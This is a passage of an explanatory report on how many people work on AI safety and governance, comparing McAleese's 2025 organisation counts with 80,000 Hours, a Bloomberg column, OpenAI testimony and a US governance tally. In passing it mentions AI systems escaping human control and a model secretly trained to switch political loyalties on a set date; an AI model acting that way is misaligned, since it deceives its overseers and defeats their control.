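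Other readers questioned the number itself. One asked in August 2022 how only 300 people could be working on a problem that had been a top priority in effective altruism for most of a decade. Hilton replied that his definitions were strict, that the field had barely existed ten years earlier, and that it had few senior people to train newcomers. He also thought nearly everyone he counted was an effective altruist, since hardly anyone outside the movement worked on existential risk from AI.

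That assumption is relevant to the objection to singling out "direct" workers. The commenter who raised the objection added that nobody knows which research reduces existential risk most, and that the agreement that exists may come partly from members of a small community talking mainly to each other. Concern about powerful AI was already spreading among AI researchers, and the commenter wanted the field to work with them to find out which research helps most.

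Hilton's calculation covers a broader group than his label suggests. The Leech input includes a fraction of ordinary academic research, much of it by people who would not describe themselves as working on existential risk, and it raises the technical average by more than a third. It counts these people only as a percentage of a very large field, so individual academics can't tell from the estimate whether they are included.

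## The 2025 count by organisation

McAleese repeated his count in September 2025. The first version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 70 technical organisations, with 620 full-time equivalents at those still active, and 45 non-technical organisations, with 489 full-time equivalents. He rounded the staff figures to 600 and 500, for a field of about 1,100 people. The rounding matters less than it did in 2022 because it changes neither figure by more than about 3%. Much larger errors come from his guesses about individual organisations' staff and from how he classified organisations as technical or non-technical.

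### How he built the lists

McAleese explains little of his method in the post, and most of what is known about it comes from his replies to comments. He found organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Ryan Kidd of MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, also gave him data. When Ben Plaut, a safety researcher at CHAI in Berkeley, asked whether the staff numbers came from Gemini too, McAleese said he had used it only to find organisations and had then visited their websites himself.

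McAleese gave more detail on LessWrong, where he also posted *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. For each organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn, its publications and the people associated with them. The final number was "an intuitive guess based on this information." At non-technical organisations that also do other work, he guessed what fraction of the staff focused on AI safety. At the large AI companies, he worked partly from research agendas and publications, and counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. The total therefore excludes engineers at those companies who spend only part of their time on safety, and he acknowledged that there could be many of them.

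His rule for including an organisation was also loose. He told one commenter that he had looked for groups that focused on or contributed significantly to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), or to non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. The 2022 count had covered only work meant to reduce existential risk. Plaut suggested that he publish his guidelines for what counts as AI safety, but the revised post contains none.

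McAleese gave every row in the 2022 count a lower bound, an upper bound and a confidence rating. The 2025 tables have a single number per row, so readers can't calculate a range for the totals as they could for 2022. The best way to judge how wrong the rows are is to compare them with what organisations and their employees report.

### The largest rows

The table below lists the nine largest active organisations in technical research and the nine largest in governance, using the revised figure for Apart Research, which runs research hackathons.

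| Technical organisation | FTEs | Non-technical organisation | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | European AI Office | 50 |
| Anthropic | 40 | Centre for the Governance of AI | 40 |
| METR | 31 | UK AI Security Institute | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 25 |
| Apart Research | 30 | CSET | 20 |
| Goodfire | 29 | Epoch AI | 20 |
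| MATS | 20 | Pause AI | 20 |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | 20 | The Future Society | 18 |
| Apollo Research | 19 | AI Objectives Institute | 16 |

The organisations in these rows account for 45% of the active technical total and 48% of the non-technical total. METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. Most of the other technical organisations are small, and 51 have 10 people or fewer.

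McAleese also assigned each technical organisation to a research category. By FTEs, the largest categories in his data are miscellaneous technical research (190), interpretability (122), evaluations (100) and LLM safety, meaning work on large language models (82). He wrote that the three largest by both number of organisations and FTEs were miscellaneous research, LLM safety and interpretability, but by FTEs evaluations is larger than LLM safety. The ranking is also shaky because he put each organisation's whole staff in one category. He counted all 40 people at Anthropic under interpretability, and without them interpretability would fall behind evaluations.

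### Errors in the tables

The first version listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. When a LessWrong reader asked whether the two rows were meant to separate the core team from hackathon volunteers, McAleese said the duplicate was a mistake and that he would remove it. The revised post lists Apart once, with 30 people, a number he does not explain.

The rows in the first technical table also don't add up to its printed total of 645; they sum to 649. In the revised post, the rows sum to 629, which matches the total in the text, but the foot of the table still shows 645.

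| | First version, as stated | First version, from the rows | Revised version, as stated | Revised version, from the rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical organisations | 70 | 69 | 70 | 69 |
| of which active | 68 | 66 | 67 | 66 |
| Technical FTEs | 645 | 649 | 629 | 629 |
| of which active | 620 | 624 | 604 | 604 |
| Non-technical organisations | 45 | 45 | 49 | 45 |
| Non-technical FTEs | 489 | 489 | 500 | 489 |

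The count of all technical staff includes 25 people who are not in the count of active technical staff. They are in three rows that McAleese marks as closed in 2024: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and a research group at New York University. MIRI still exists, and his non-technical table lists five people there as advocates.

For technical work, 604 is the better figure because it removes the duplicate and matches the rows. For non-technical work, the revised total of 500 may well be an improvement, but readers can't check it from the post because McAleese added a net four organisations and 11 people without updating the printed table. The additions appear only in his linked spreadsheet, so the breakdown later in this section uses the original 489.

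Six organisations appear in both tables: the UK AI Security Institute, Epoch AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the Center for AI Safety and MIRI. This is reasonable where an organisation has both technical and non-technical staff. The split is harder to follow at Epoch AI, where McAleese put 20 people in the non-technical table and five in the technical one but categorised both groups as forecasting.

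Anthropic has 40 people in the technical table but is missing from the non-technical one, where OpenAI and DeepMind have 10 each. The commenter sean o h, who directs a programme on AI strategy, safety and governance at the University of Cambridge, could see a case for including all of the leading companies or none of them. He was wrong that OpenAI was missing, but right that Anthropic and xAI were. McAleese agreed to add more companies. If Anthropic had as many governance staff as McAleese listed for each of the other two, omitting it lowered the non-technical total by about 10.

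### Who is missing from the technical total

Plaut made the most general objection, arguing that McAleese had counted people who work at AI safety organisations, and that this is well below the number who work on AI safety. Some researchers, particularly in universities, work almost entirely on safety without using the label or belonging to a group that does. Plaut accepted that the count also included people at safety organisations who don't work on safety, but expected this error to be smaller. He suggested describing the result as the number of people at AI safety organisations.

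McAleese said he totally agreed. For example, he said, the count would miss a self-described LLM researcher who divides their time between ordinary benchmarking and new alignment methods. He said he might add an "other" category, but the revised post doesn't have one and still describes its totals as the number of people working on AI safety.

The 2022 count had a row for independent researchers and trainees, with 80 people. The nearest equivalents in the 2025 count are two rows of one person each, for Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy. Adding the 2022 row unchanged would bring the 2025 technical total to 684.

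That could count some people twice, because the 2025 table has rows for several programmes that train or host researchers. MATS, Apart Research, Constellation, the London Initiative for AI Safety, PIBBSS and a Harvard student team have 88 people in total. McAleese does not say whether these are employees or participants. If they are participants, the rows already cover many of the people who would have been in "Other" in 2022. If they are employees, many of them probably organise the programmes, and the table leaves out the trainees.

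Several readers thought that particular rows were too low. Plaut put CHAI at about 18 technical FTEs, but the table lists 10, even after revision. He has inside knowledge of the group, and his figure already excludes people on its website who don't work on safety. McAleese counted 25 there in 2022, after a long argument about whether to include students, so the drop to 10 probably has more to do with his method than with CHAI's size.

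On LessWrong, one reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised that the figures for DeepMind and Anthropic were so small. McAleese replied that he could be underestimating both because the companies had been growing quickly.

The largest discrepancy is at the UK AI Security Institute. McAleese gave it 50 technical FTEs, more than any other organisation, but it now reports more than 100 technical staff. Some of them may have joined after September 2025, and a few may do work that he would not have counted. Even so, his count was probably too low by dozens of people. Using 18 for CHAI, 40 for DeepMind and 100 for the institute would raise the technical total from 604 to 672.

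Chinese research is also thinly covered. The technical table has one group from a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 people. Plaut said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly call themselves AI safety groups, and linked to one in Beijing. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names three Chinese institutions that have done substantial work on safety evaluations: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. None is in McAleese's technical table. Much of their testing is for output that the Chinese government considers harmful to the country's image, which few people in the field would call AI safety work, but some is for catastrophic risks such as help with making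 dangerous chemicals.

Another reader estimated the undercount from McAleese's own revisions. The 2022 post put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, but the 2025 post implied it was more than 100. The reader suggested that each new count adds people who had already been in the field for years, and that if this pattern held, the true 2025 total was 50% to 100% higher than the post's figure, or roughly 900 to 1,200.

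McAleese said he revised the figures because he had included more organisations and changed how he projected numbers backwards. In 2022 he assumed that an organisation started with one person and grew steadily, but in 2025 he gave it its present size from the day it was founded. All 30 of DeepMind's safety researchers therefore appear in the 2010 figure. The new method undermines the reader's calculation because it raises past figures even if no new researchers are found.

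The first reason supports the reader, though. The 2025 technical table lists 39 organisations, research groups and individuals that McAleese dates to 2022 or earlier, but his 2022 table named only 21 organisations. A few may have started too late in 2022 to be included, and others may have been counted in the "Other" row, but he must have missed some. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that dozens of organisations were still missing in 2025 and listed some, none of which McAleese had come across in his search. An undercount of 50% is therefore plausible, but the argument from past revisions does not establish it.

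### Who is wrongly in the non-technical total

Most complaints about the non-technical table, by contrast, were that its counts were too high. McAleese counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, where sean o h works. The centre covers a broad range of AI governance, ethics and humanities topics, and sean o h thought that perhaps a quarter of this work was relevant to governing very powerful AI. That would reduce the count to about six. Part of that quarter is the Kinds of Intelligence project, which mainly tests and benchmarks AI systems and advises policymakers on the results, so some of the six belong in the technical table if people are sorted by task.

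McAleese said he might have overestimated some of the fractions and offered to lower this one. In 2022, a reader's similar objections led him to cut his figure for the centre from 10 to 4. The same reader also thought the CSET figure of 10 was too high, and that figure is now 20.

The Cambridge commenter expected a similar problem at other broad organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has 15 people in the table. The AI Now Institute, also with 15, is probably another case because it works on AI policy in general. Someone who studies how employers use facial recognition works on AI governance in the ordinary sense, but does not fit a definition based on existential risk.

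McAleese gives 10 people to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presents as its counterpart to the British and American institutes. According to Singer and colleagues, it is a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China in international discussions. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University, and it had no formal secretariat when they wrote. Its experts hold jobs at the member institutions, so the association itself probably doesn't account for 10 full-time posts.

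### Technical staff at government bodies

The European AI Office is the largest non-technical organisation in the count, with 50 people. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. According to the Commission's *European AI Office* page, it has more than 125 staff in six units, only one of which is for AI safety. Other units promote AI in robotics, health and industry, so McAleese was right not to count everyone.

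McAleese's figure of 50 is close to the size of the safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported in 2026 that the unit had over 40 people, citing an answer by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, to a question in the European Parliament. Virkkunen also said that most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, but that does not make them technical safety researchers. A cybersecurity specialist might mainly write requests for information from AI companies. However, the office also evaluates models, and the people who do that have much the same job as the evaluators in London whom McAleese counted as technical.

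He divided staff between the technical and non-technical tables inconsistently. He put two thirds of the UK institute's staff in the technical table and one third in the non-technical one, which is sensible because it has research teams as well as policy and strategy teams. But he put all 10 people at its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the non-technical table, although Singer and colleagues say it also tests models for biological and cyber capabilities. He did the same with the five people at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to run safety evaluations of Chinese models.

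If half of the European row and everyone in the American and Beijing rows did technical work, 40 people would move from the governance table to the technical one. That is probably near the highest plausible number, since the American and Beijing bodies must employ some policy staff. The size of the field would not change, but the gap between the two totals would grow by 80.

### What kinds of employer make up the 489

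McAleese sorted the non-technical organisations by activity and counted 223 people in governance, 161 in research, 79 in advocacy, 20 in forecasting, five in whistleblower support and one at a watchdog. The governance and research labels overlap too much to be informative, because he files the Centre for the Governance of AI under governance and CSET under research, although both do research on AI policy. Sorting the same rows by employer is more informative.

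| Kind of employer | Organisations | FTEs | Share of the 489 | Largest rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think tanks and research non-profits | 22 | 216 | 44% | Centre for the Governance of AI (40), Epoch AI (20) |
| Government and government-backed bodies | 5 | 100 | 20% | European AI Office (50), UK AI Security Institute (25) |
| Advocacy, watchdog and whistleblower groups | 11 | 85 | 17% | Pause AI (20), The Future Society (18) |
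| University centres | 4 | 53 | 11% | Leverhulme Centre (25), CSET (20) |
| AI companies | 2 | 20 | 4% | OpenAI (10), DeepMind (10) |
| Funders | 1 | 15 | 3% | Open Philanthropy (15) |

Some organisations fit more than one group. The Future Society does policy research as well as advocacy, and some of the research non-profits also lobby. The China AI Safety and Development Association is among the government-backed bodies because its leaders say it has the government's support, although its exact relationship to the state is unclear.

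Most of the 489 do governance work in the broad sense of research, policy-making and advocacy. The clearest exceptions are the 48 people at Epoch AI, AI Impacts, Open Philanthropy, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the AI Whistleblower Initiative. Excluding them leaves about 440, so using the non-technical total as a count of governance staff overstates their number by about 11%, before any correction for broad institutes such as the Leverhulme Centre.

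Governance research in the narrow sense is a much smaller group. Think tanks, research non-profits and university centres together have 269 people, or 241 without Epoch AI, AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk. If only a quarter of the people at the Leverhulme Centre and the Ada Lovelace Institute work on risks from very powerful AI, about 210 remain, or 43% of the 489. Almost a fifth of those 210 work at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The figure omits researchers inside governments and companies, because the tables don't separate them from their colleagues, but it includes support staff wherever McAleese counted them from a team page.

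It also omits people without a listed employer. Of the 45 or so Google Scholar profiles labelled "AI governance" in 2022, about eight belonged to people McAleese had not already counted. By 2025 there were more than 300 such profiles, but he did not check how many of them belonged to people at organisations in his table. If the proportion were the same as in 2022, more than 50 people would be missing. Many academics who use the label probably study privacy, bias or company ethics, so only some would belong in a count of people working on catastrophic risks.

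## Higher totals since 2025: 80,000 Hours and safety staff at AI companies

80,000 Hours now estimates that a few thousand people work on the most serious risks from AI, well above McAleese's 2025 total of 1,100. A newspaper columnist puts the number of safety staff at the leading AI companies at about 370, several times McAleese's figure for the same group. Most of the difference probably comes from wider definitions. But the gap at OpenAI is so large that McAleese probably missed people who fit his own definition.

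### A few thousand people

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives McAleese's 1,100 as the number of people working on existential risks from AI. It says this might be an undercount, because he included only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety.

McAleese's total may well be too low, but the explanation isn't quite right. His non-technical table includes the Leverhulme Centre, CSET, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study AI policy or technology policy in general and account for 75 of his 489 non-technical people. A better reason to expect an undercount is that he missed the unaffiliated university researchers Plaut mentioned and left out company engineers who work on safety part of the time.

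The few thousand are people who focus on the most important risks raised by artificial general intelligence. 80,000 Hours lists five main worries:

- AI systems that pursue goals of their own and escape human control
- small groups that use AI to gain unprecedented power
- easier access to dangerous technologies such as bioweapons
- the welfare of digital beings
- conflict, possibly including a war between great powers

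McAleese's tables mostly cover the first of these. A biologist who works to stop people from designing a pathogen with AI would fit 80,000 Hours' description, but McAleese probably wouldn't have found their employer when searching for AI safety organisations.

80,000 Hours gives no calculation or range for its estimate of a few thousand and doesn't separate technical from governance staff, so readers can't check the figure as they could Hilton's estimate of 400.

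### Around 1,000 on alignment, tens on other risks

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, part of its 2026 career guide, gives lower numbers, with probably around 1,000 people working on alignment and control and tens working on many other AI risks.

The 1,000 is based on McAleese's earlier count of 600 technical and 500 non-technical researchers, which is cited in a footnote and is the only technical-to-governance split in either publication. But the main text describes the 1,000 as people doing research into control and alignment. McAleese's non-technical group does governance, advocacy and other work, so by his figures no more than about 600 people could be doing that research. Even 600 is too high if one agrees with Nguyen and Barnett that evaluating a model's capabilities is mostly indirect work.

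The guide gives "tens" as the number of people directly focused on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power. The footnote to that sentence cites the source of a graph of economic history, apparently because of a numbering mistake, so it doesn't support the figure. The number also depends on what counts as "directly" focused. One of the guide's examples of this risk is an AI model that someone has secretly trained to switch its political loyalties on a certain date. A researcher developing ways to detect such hidden behaviour would probably be counted among the 1,000 people in alignment, even though the work also helps prevent a takeover by humans.

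| Figure | Whom it covers | Basis given |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | people working on existential risks from AI | McAleese's 2025 count |
| a few thousand | people focused on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence | none |
| around 1,000 | people working on alignment and control | McAleese's 2025 count |
| tens | people directly focused on AI-enabled concentration of power | none |
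| a handful | people working on how to treat digital minds | none |

The smaller figures do not simply add up to the larger one. If 1,000 people work on loss of control and 50 on each of the other four worries, the total is 1,200. That is 800 short of 2,000, about the lowest number most readers would call a few thousand.

Some of the 800 could work on the risk that AI is misused to make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours says only that "many" other risks have tens of people working on them, so this one could have more. It puts philanthropic funding for pandemic prevention at $1 billion a year, which must pay for far more than a few dozen staff, although only part of that work concerns AI. The rest of the 800 could be people McAleese missed who work on alignment at universities and companies, in which case the guide's figure of 1,000 is too low.

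Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and wrote the career guide, has suggested a higher number for alignment. A reader of his newsletter asked whether anyone had analysed how many people work on each type of risk, such as misalignment and misuse. Todd replied that he was "pretty confident", from knowing the organisations in the field, that the number working on misalignment was in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. He thought many of the other risks received less attention. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned more recent estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions), but that these were unpublished.

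Todd's reply is consistent with the 1,100 in his guide if he meant only the order of magnitude, since 1,100 is much closer to "thousands" than to "tens of thousands". If he meant at least 2,000, his reply implies about twice as many people as the guide. The commissioned estimates might help show which is closer to the true number, but 80,000 Hours does not cite the superforecaster. In both publications, the headcounts that have a cited source rely on McAleese.

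The guide's spending figures offer a rough check on the headcount. 80,000 Hours puts spending on alignment and control at about $1 billion, which it calls an upper estimate. Divided among 1,000 people, that is $1 million each. Farquhar estimated that industry spent roughly $300,000 per researcher in 2016, and at that rate $1 billion would pay for about 3,300 people. Salaries and computing bills have grown a lot since then, so 3,300 is probably too high. The spending figure is also accurate only to an order of magnitude, so it can't show whether the field has 1,000 people or 3,000.

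The distinction hardly matters for career advice. The guide says that readers who change career would likely be among the first 10,000 people to work on these problems, which is true whether the field has 1,100 people or 3,000. The distinction matters more by McAleese's standard, which sets the minimum at a few thousand full-time equivalents. A field of 3,000 people may have reached that minimum, while one of 1,100 is far below it.

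### A tally of four companies

The other high figure covers only AI companies. In her March 2026 column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Bloomberg's Parmy Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She called her figures a rough estimate.

Mentat, a site that curates AI news, summarizes the column in *Safety's rounding error*. The summary gives Olson's total as roughly 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employ. The total is much less exact than it looks because, according to Mentat, Olson does not disclose how she counted or define a safety role.

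Mentat also gives about 200 people for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If Olson used those numbers, that leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. The table compares her tally with McAleese's rows from six months earlier. He did not list OpenAI among his nine largest technical organisations, the smallest of which had 19 people, so his technical count for OpenAI can't be more than 19.

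| Company | McAleese, technical | McAleese, non-technical | Olson, all safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | at most 19 | 10 | about 200 |
| Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 70 | 10 | about 170 |
| Total | at most 89 | 20 | 373, including two or three at xAI |

Olson's total is more than three times McAleese's, even when McAleese's non-technical staff are included. OpenAI accounts for about two thirds of the gap. Some hiring must have happened between September and March, but six months is too short for OpenAI's safety staff to have grown sevenfold.

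### Who the 200 people at OpenAI are

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, gave the same figure two months later while testifying in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) lists the groups he described. His testimony is better evidence than a columnist's estimate, since he oversees the company's safety work and was speaking in court. But the two figures may not be independent, because Olson could have got hers from OpenAI.

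Kolter's 200 people do several kinds of work. The alignment team helps train models to behave in line with human values, and anyone counting technical safety researchers would include it. The preparedness team works on the company's Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking and limiting severe risks from its models. METR and Apollo Research do much the same testing for those risks, and McAleese counted both as technical organisations.

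The safety systems team is harder to classify, because it works on guardrails as well as evaluations. Guardrails might stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, but they might also stop it from writing sexual content. The model policy team develops the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Writing rules is closer to governance than to machine learning research, although these rules apply only to one company's products. Other teams carry out investigations, presumably into people who misuse those products.

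Under his narrower rule for companies, McAleese would have been right to leave out many of the 200. But his figure of at most 19 is correct only if fewer than one in ten of them are technical safety researchers, which seems too low for a group that includes an alignment team, a preparedness team and people who run evaluations. OpenAI would have 50 technical researchers if a quarter of the 200 met his definition, and 100 if half did.

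His earlier figure also suggests that the row is too low. His 2022 figure for OpenAI was 20 technical researchers, so by his numbers its safety research did not grow in three years. OpenAI dissolved two teams in that time, its AGI readiness team and its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Kolter said that other teams now do some of that research. An outsider who counts the members of named teams would record those closures as losses and could easily miss the people who continued the work elsewhere in the company.

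### What counts as safety at an AI company

Olson uses "safety" more broadly than most others who have counted the field. Her reasons for concern are that AI makes errors, is largely untested in real use and has had toxic effects on mental health. By that standard, an engineer who improves a chatbot's replies to users in distress works on safety. Hilton and McAleese would have left that engineer out because the work is not aimed at reducing existential risk.

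Mentat similarly objects that alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. Trust and safety departments moderate content and remove abusive users, and large internet companies had them long before losing control of AI became a common worry. A broad tally could also include the security staff who protect a company's models from theft. Policy staff belong on the governance side of McAleese's count, so adding all 373 people to the technical side would distort the ratio of technical to governance staff.

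Google DeepMind has a similar mixture of roles. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in a survey of technical safety research, lists teams for interpretability, risk assessment and preventing loss of control, all of which easily fit McAleese's definition. It also lists a mitigations team, whose work includes banning accounts, training models to refuse harmful requests and making them harder to jailbreak (trick into breaking their rules). Banning accounts is ordinary trust and safety work. Making a model harder to jailbreak could stop it from causing a minor nuisance or from helping with a bioweapon, depending on the request.

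*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the authors' AGI Safety and Alignment Team as the main group at Google DeepMind working directly on technical approaches to existential risk. It also says the team now focuses more on "landing things in production", meaning getting its methods used in the company's AI systems. This makes the team harder to count. Inventing a way to monitor a model is clearly safety research, but it is less clear how to classify the engineers who then maintain the monitor in a product.

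In 2024, a member of the team said that any count from 30 to 50 people was defensible for its AGI alignment and frontier safety teams, depending on who was included. That range excluded people working on present-day safety. The teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024.

McAleese's figure of 30 for September 2025 is therefore at the bottom of a range that was already a year old. If the teams had kept growing by 37% a year, they would have had roughly 40 to 70 people when he counted them and 50 to 80 when Olson did. This estimate supports the claim of the LessWrong reader who told McAleese that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people.

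Subtracting 50 to 80 from the 170 people left over in Olson's tally leaves 90 to 120 at Anthropic, compared with McAleese's estimate of 40. This figure is weak because it combines a columnist's total with a guess about DeepMind's growth, and it would be too high if Olson included DeepMind's current safety staff. Still, McAleese thought he might be underestimating the numbers at both companies.

### The share of staff

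Olson's figure of 3.4% is a poor guide to how much of the companies' research concerns safety, because the four companies' 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. 80,000 Hours says in its career guide that there are probably fewer than 10,000 frontier AI researchers in the whole world. If that is right, many of the 11,000 must not be researchers, and safety staff would be a larger share of the researchers than of all employees.

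The share of staff working on safety also depends on whether the employer is taken to be Google DeepMind or all of Google. The total of 11,000 can only include DeepMind's own staff, because Google has far more employees. Yet Google DeepMind said in a recruitment post that its safety team sets an approach for all of Google and is small relative to the company. Including all of Google's employees in the total would reduce the share to a small fraction of 1%, without changing the number of safety staff.

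The four-company average also hides large differences between the companies. Mentat points out that it makes xAI look better than it should, since xAI's two or three safety staff make up less than 1% of the 373. The share can also fall while safety teams are growing. According to Mentat, news reports three days after Olson's column said that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If OpenAI hired 100 more safety staff in that time, their number would rise by half, but their share of the workforce would still fall.

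### What the company figures add to the total

McAleese's total stays well below a few thousand even with a generous count of company staff. His revised technical rows and his original non-technical rows add up to 1,093 people. Replacing his figures for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic with Olson's 373 raises the total to about 1,360. Also using the higher figures for the UK AI Security Institute and for CHAI, the Berkeley group, brings it to a little over 1,400.

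One of McAleese's readers suggested that the true number of technical people could be twice his count of 604. Even then, adding all 489 non-technical people gives about 1,700, short of the few thousand that 80,000 Hours estimates. That estimate probably includes many people whom neither McAleese nor Olson set out to count, such as academics outside the recognised safety groups and specialists in pandemics or international conflict whose work concerns AI.

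## Counts of governance and policy staff alone

Recent comparisons between governance staff and technical researchers depend on McAleese's 2025 figure of 489 non-technical people. Three sources that cover only governance provide a check on it: a list of individuals who work on AI governance in the United States, staff numbers from government bodies, and the number of academics who describe their field as AI governance on Google Scholar. The first two suggest that he missed people in American policy organisations and in the British government. The government staff numbers also show that his total could change by more than 100 depending on how many of the EU's AI regulators it includes.

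### Researchers and advocates in the United States

Jason Green-Lowe, who worked at an American advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, counted people one at a time and published the results in 2025 in the third post of his series *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He estimated that 202.5 full-time equivalents did AI governance research in the United States and 55.75 did advocacy. That is 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and he was confident the true ratio under his method was between 3 and 4.

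Green-Lowe worked from the public websites of organisations he knew, supplemented by LinkedIn, and left out anyone whose biography did not mention AI governance. He then sorted people by job title, counting researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors and government relations staff as advocates. He divided support staff between the two groups in proportion to how much research and advocacy their organisation did.

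People who seemed to spend only part of their time on AI governance counted as half a person. Managers who oversaw both research and advocacy counted as half a researcher and half an advocate. A manager who also worked on other topics would presumably count as a quarter of each, which may explain the three quarters of an advocate in the count.

These fractions are less precise than they look. Green-Lowe says he made a "snap judgment" about whether each person worked on AI governance, and that the whole list took him only a few hours. A think-tank fellow counts as half a person whether they spend a tenth of the week on AI or most of it. These errors partly cancel out over 250 people, unless biographies generally exaggerate how much time people spend on AI.

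He also kept the list private, because many organisations in Washington prefer not to be known for working on catastrophic risks from AI. He offered to show it to people with a legitimate reason. Readers can't check individual entries in the list, which is how they found many of the errors in McAleese's tables.

Green-Lowe excluded government employees, most students, professors without a link to a policy institute, and anyone who worked on technical alignment or field-building. He also excluded the 10 people at his own organisation, because it had failed to get funding and he expected most of them to need jobs in other fields soon. They were still working on AI policy when he made the count, and adding them as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1. The series argues that funders should move money from research to advocacy, so a high ratio helped his case. But at least one of his choices, leaving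 out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, lowered the ratio.

The division between researchers and advocates is also less clear than job titles suggest, since researchers brief politicians too. Green-Lowe calculated that if researchers spent 10% of their time on advocacy and were half as effective at it as professionals, there would be the equivalent of about 180 researchers and 65 advocates, a ratio of nearly three to one. However, a headcount measures time, so it should not include the discount for effectiveness. Without that discount, there are 182 researchers and 76 advocates, a ratio of 2.4 to one.

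He mentions in passing the sizes of three British organisations, as examples of research groups he left out. These three and Epoch AI allow a direct comparison with McAleese's figures.

| Organisation | Green-Lowe | McAleese | Where McAleese put them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 32 | 40 | non-technical |
| Apollo Research | 20 | 19 | technical |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 12 | 5 | non-technical |
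| Epoch AI | 22 | 25 | 20 non-technical, 5 technical |

Green-Lowe and McAleese agree fairly well on size. Green-Lowe counted 32 research positions at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and McAleese counted 40 people. The other eight could be operations staff or people who joined in the months between the counts. The bigger disagreement is over Apollo Research. Both found about 20 people there, but Green-Lowe classified them as governance researchers and McAleese as technical. Neither classification is unreasonable, because Apollo's test results are useful to regulators. Moving these 20 or so people from one category to the other changes the difference between the technical and governance totals by about 40.

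Their totals for the United States are much further apart. Sorting McAleese's non-technical rows by where each organisation has its main office gives roughly 130 to 150 people at American organisations of the kinds Green-Lowe counted, while Green-Lowe found 258. For advocacy alone, McAleese's American rows include about 25 people, less than half of Green-Lowe's figure. Part of that difference arises because McAleese gives each organisation a single category, so a research institute's communications staff are not counted under advocacy.

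The larger gap probably has two causes. Green-Lowe used a broader definition, including anyone who seemed to support some kind of active AI governance, whether or not they would say they worked on AI safety. He also knew the field from three years of working in it, and he describes programmes that focus on catastrophic risks but present themselves as parts of mainstream think tanks. McAleese searched the web for AI safety organisations and could easily have missed these programmes. Replacing McAleese's American rows with Green-Lowe's figure would raise the non-technical total from 489 to about 600. Because Green-Lowe's list is private, readers can't tell how many of the extra people work on catastrophic risks.

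Even 258 people would be a small group by Washington's standards. Green-Lowe has cited 299 corporate lobbyists, though he agreed with a reader that the number of lobbyists is a poor measure of influence and total spending would be a better one.

### Government staff in Britain and the United States

Green-Lowe left out government employees because they are not supposed to advocate particular policies. McAleese included them, and his estimates for the two largest employers can be compared with official figures.

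The UK AI Security Institute said it had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. A month later, McAleese counted 75 people there, 50 technical and 25 non-technical. His technical figure was therefore about 40 too low when he published it, and later hiring explains little of the gap between his figure and the 100 or more technical staff the institute now reports.

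The non-technical figure is harder to correct. Subtracting 90 from 250 leaves about 160 people, more than six times McAleese's 25. The AI Security Institute says only that they work in policy, operations and strategy teams, without giving the size of each. It has an annual budget of £66 million and gives out more than £15 million in research grants, so many of the 160 must work on finance, recruitment, security and grants. McAleese's figure should have been 40 if a quarter of them worked on policy and strategy, or 80 if half did. His 25 would be right only if about five in six did other work, which seems too many for an institute whose stated purpose is to inform governments.

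McAleese's table also has no row for the British civil servants who make AI policy outside the institute. In a February 2024 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a minister said the government's AI Policy Directorate and the institute together had roughly 200 officials. They included teams for regulation, international engagement and the country's own AI capability. Ten officials worked in a central function that kept the government's register of AI risks.

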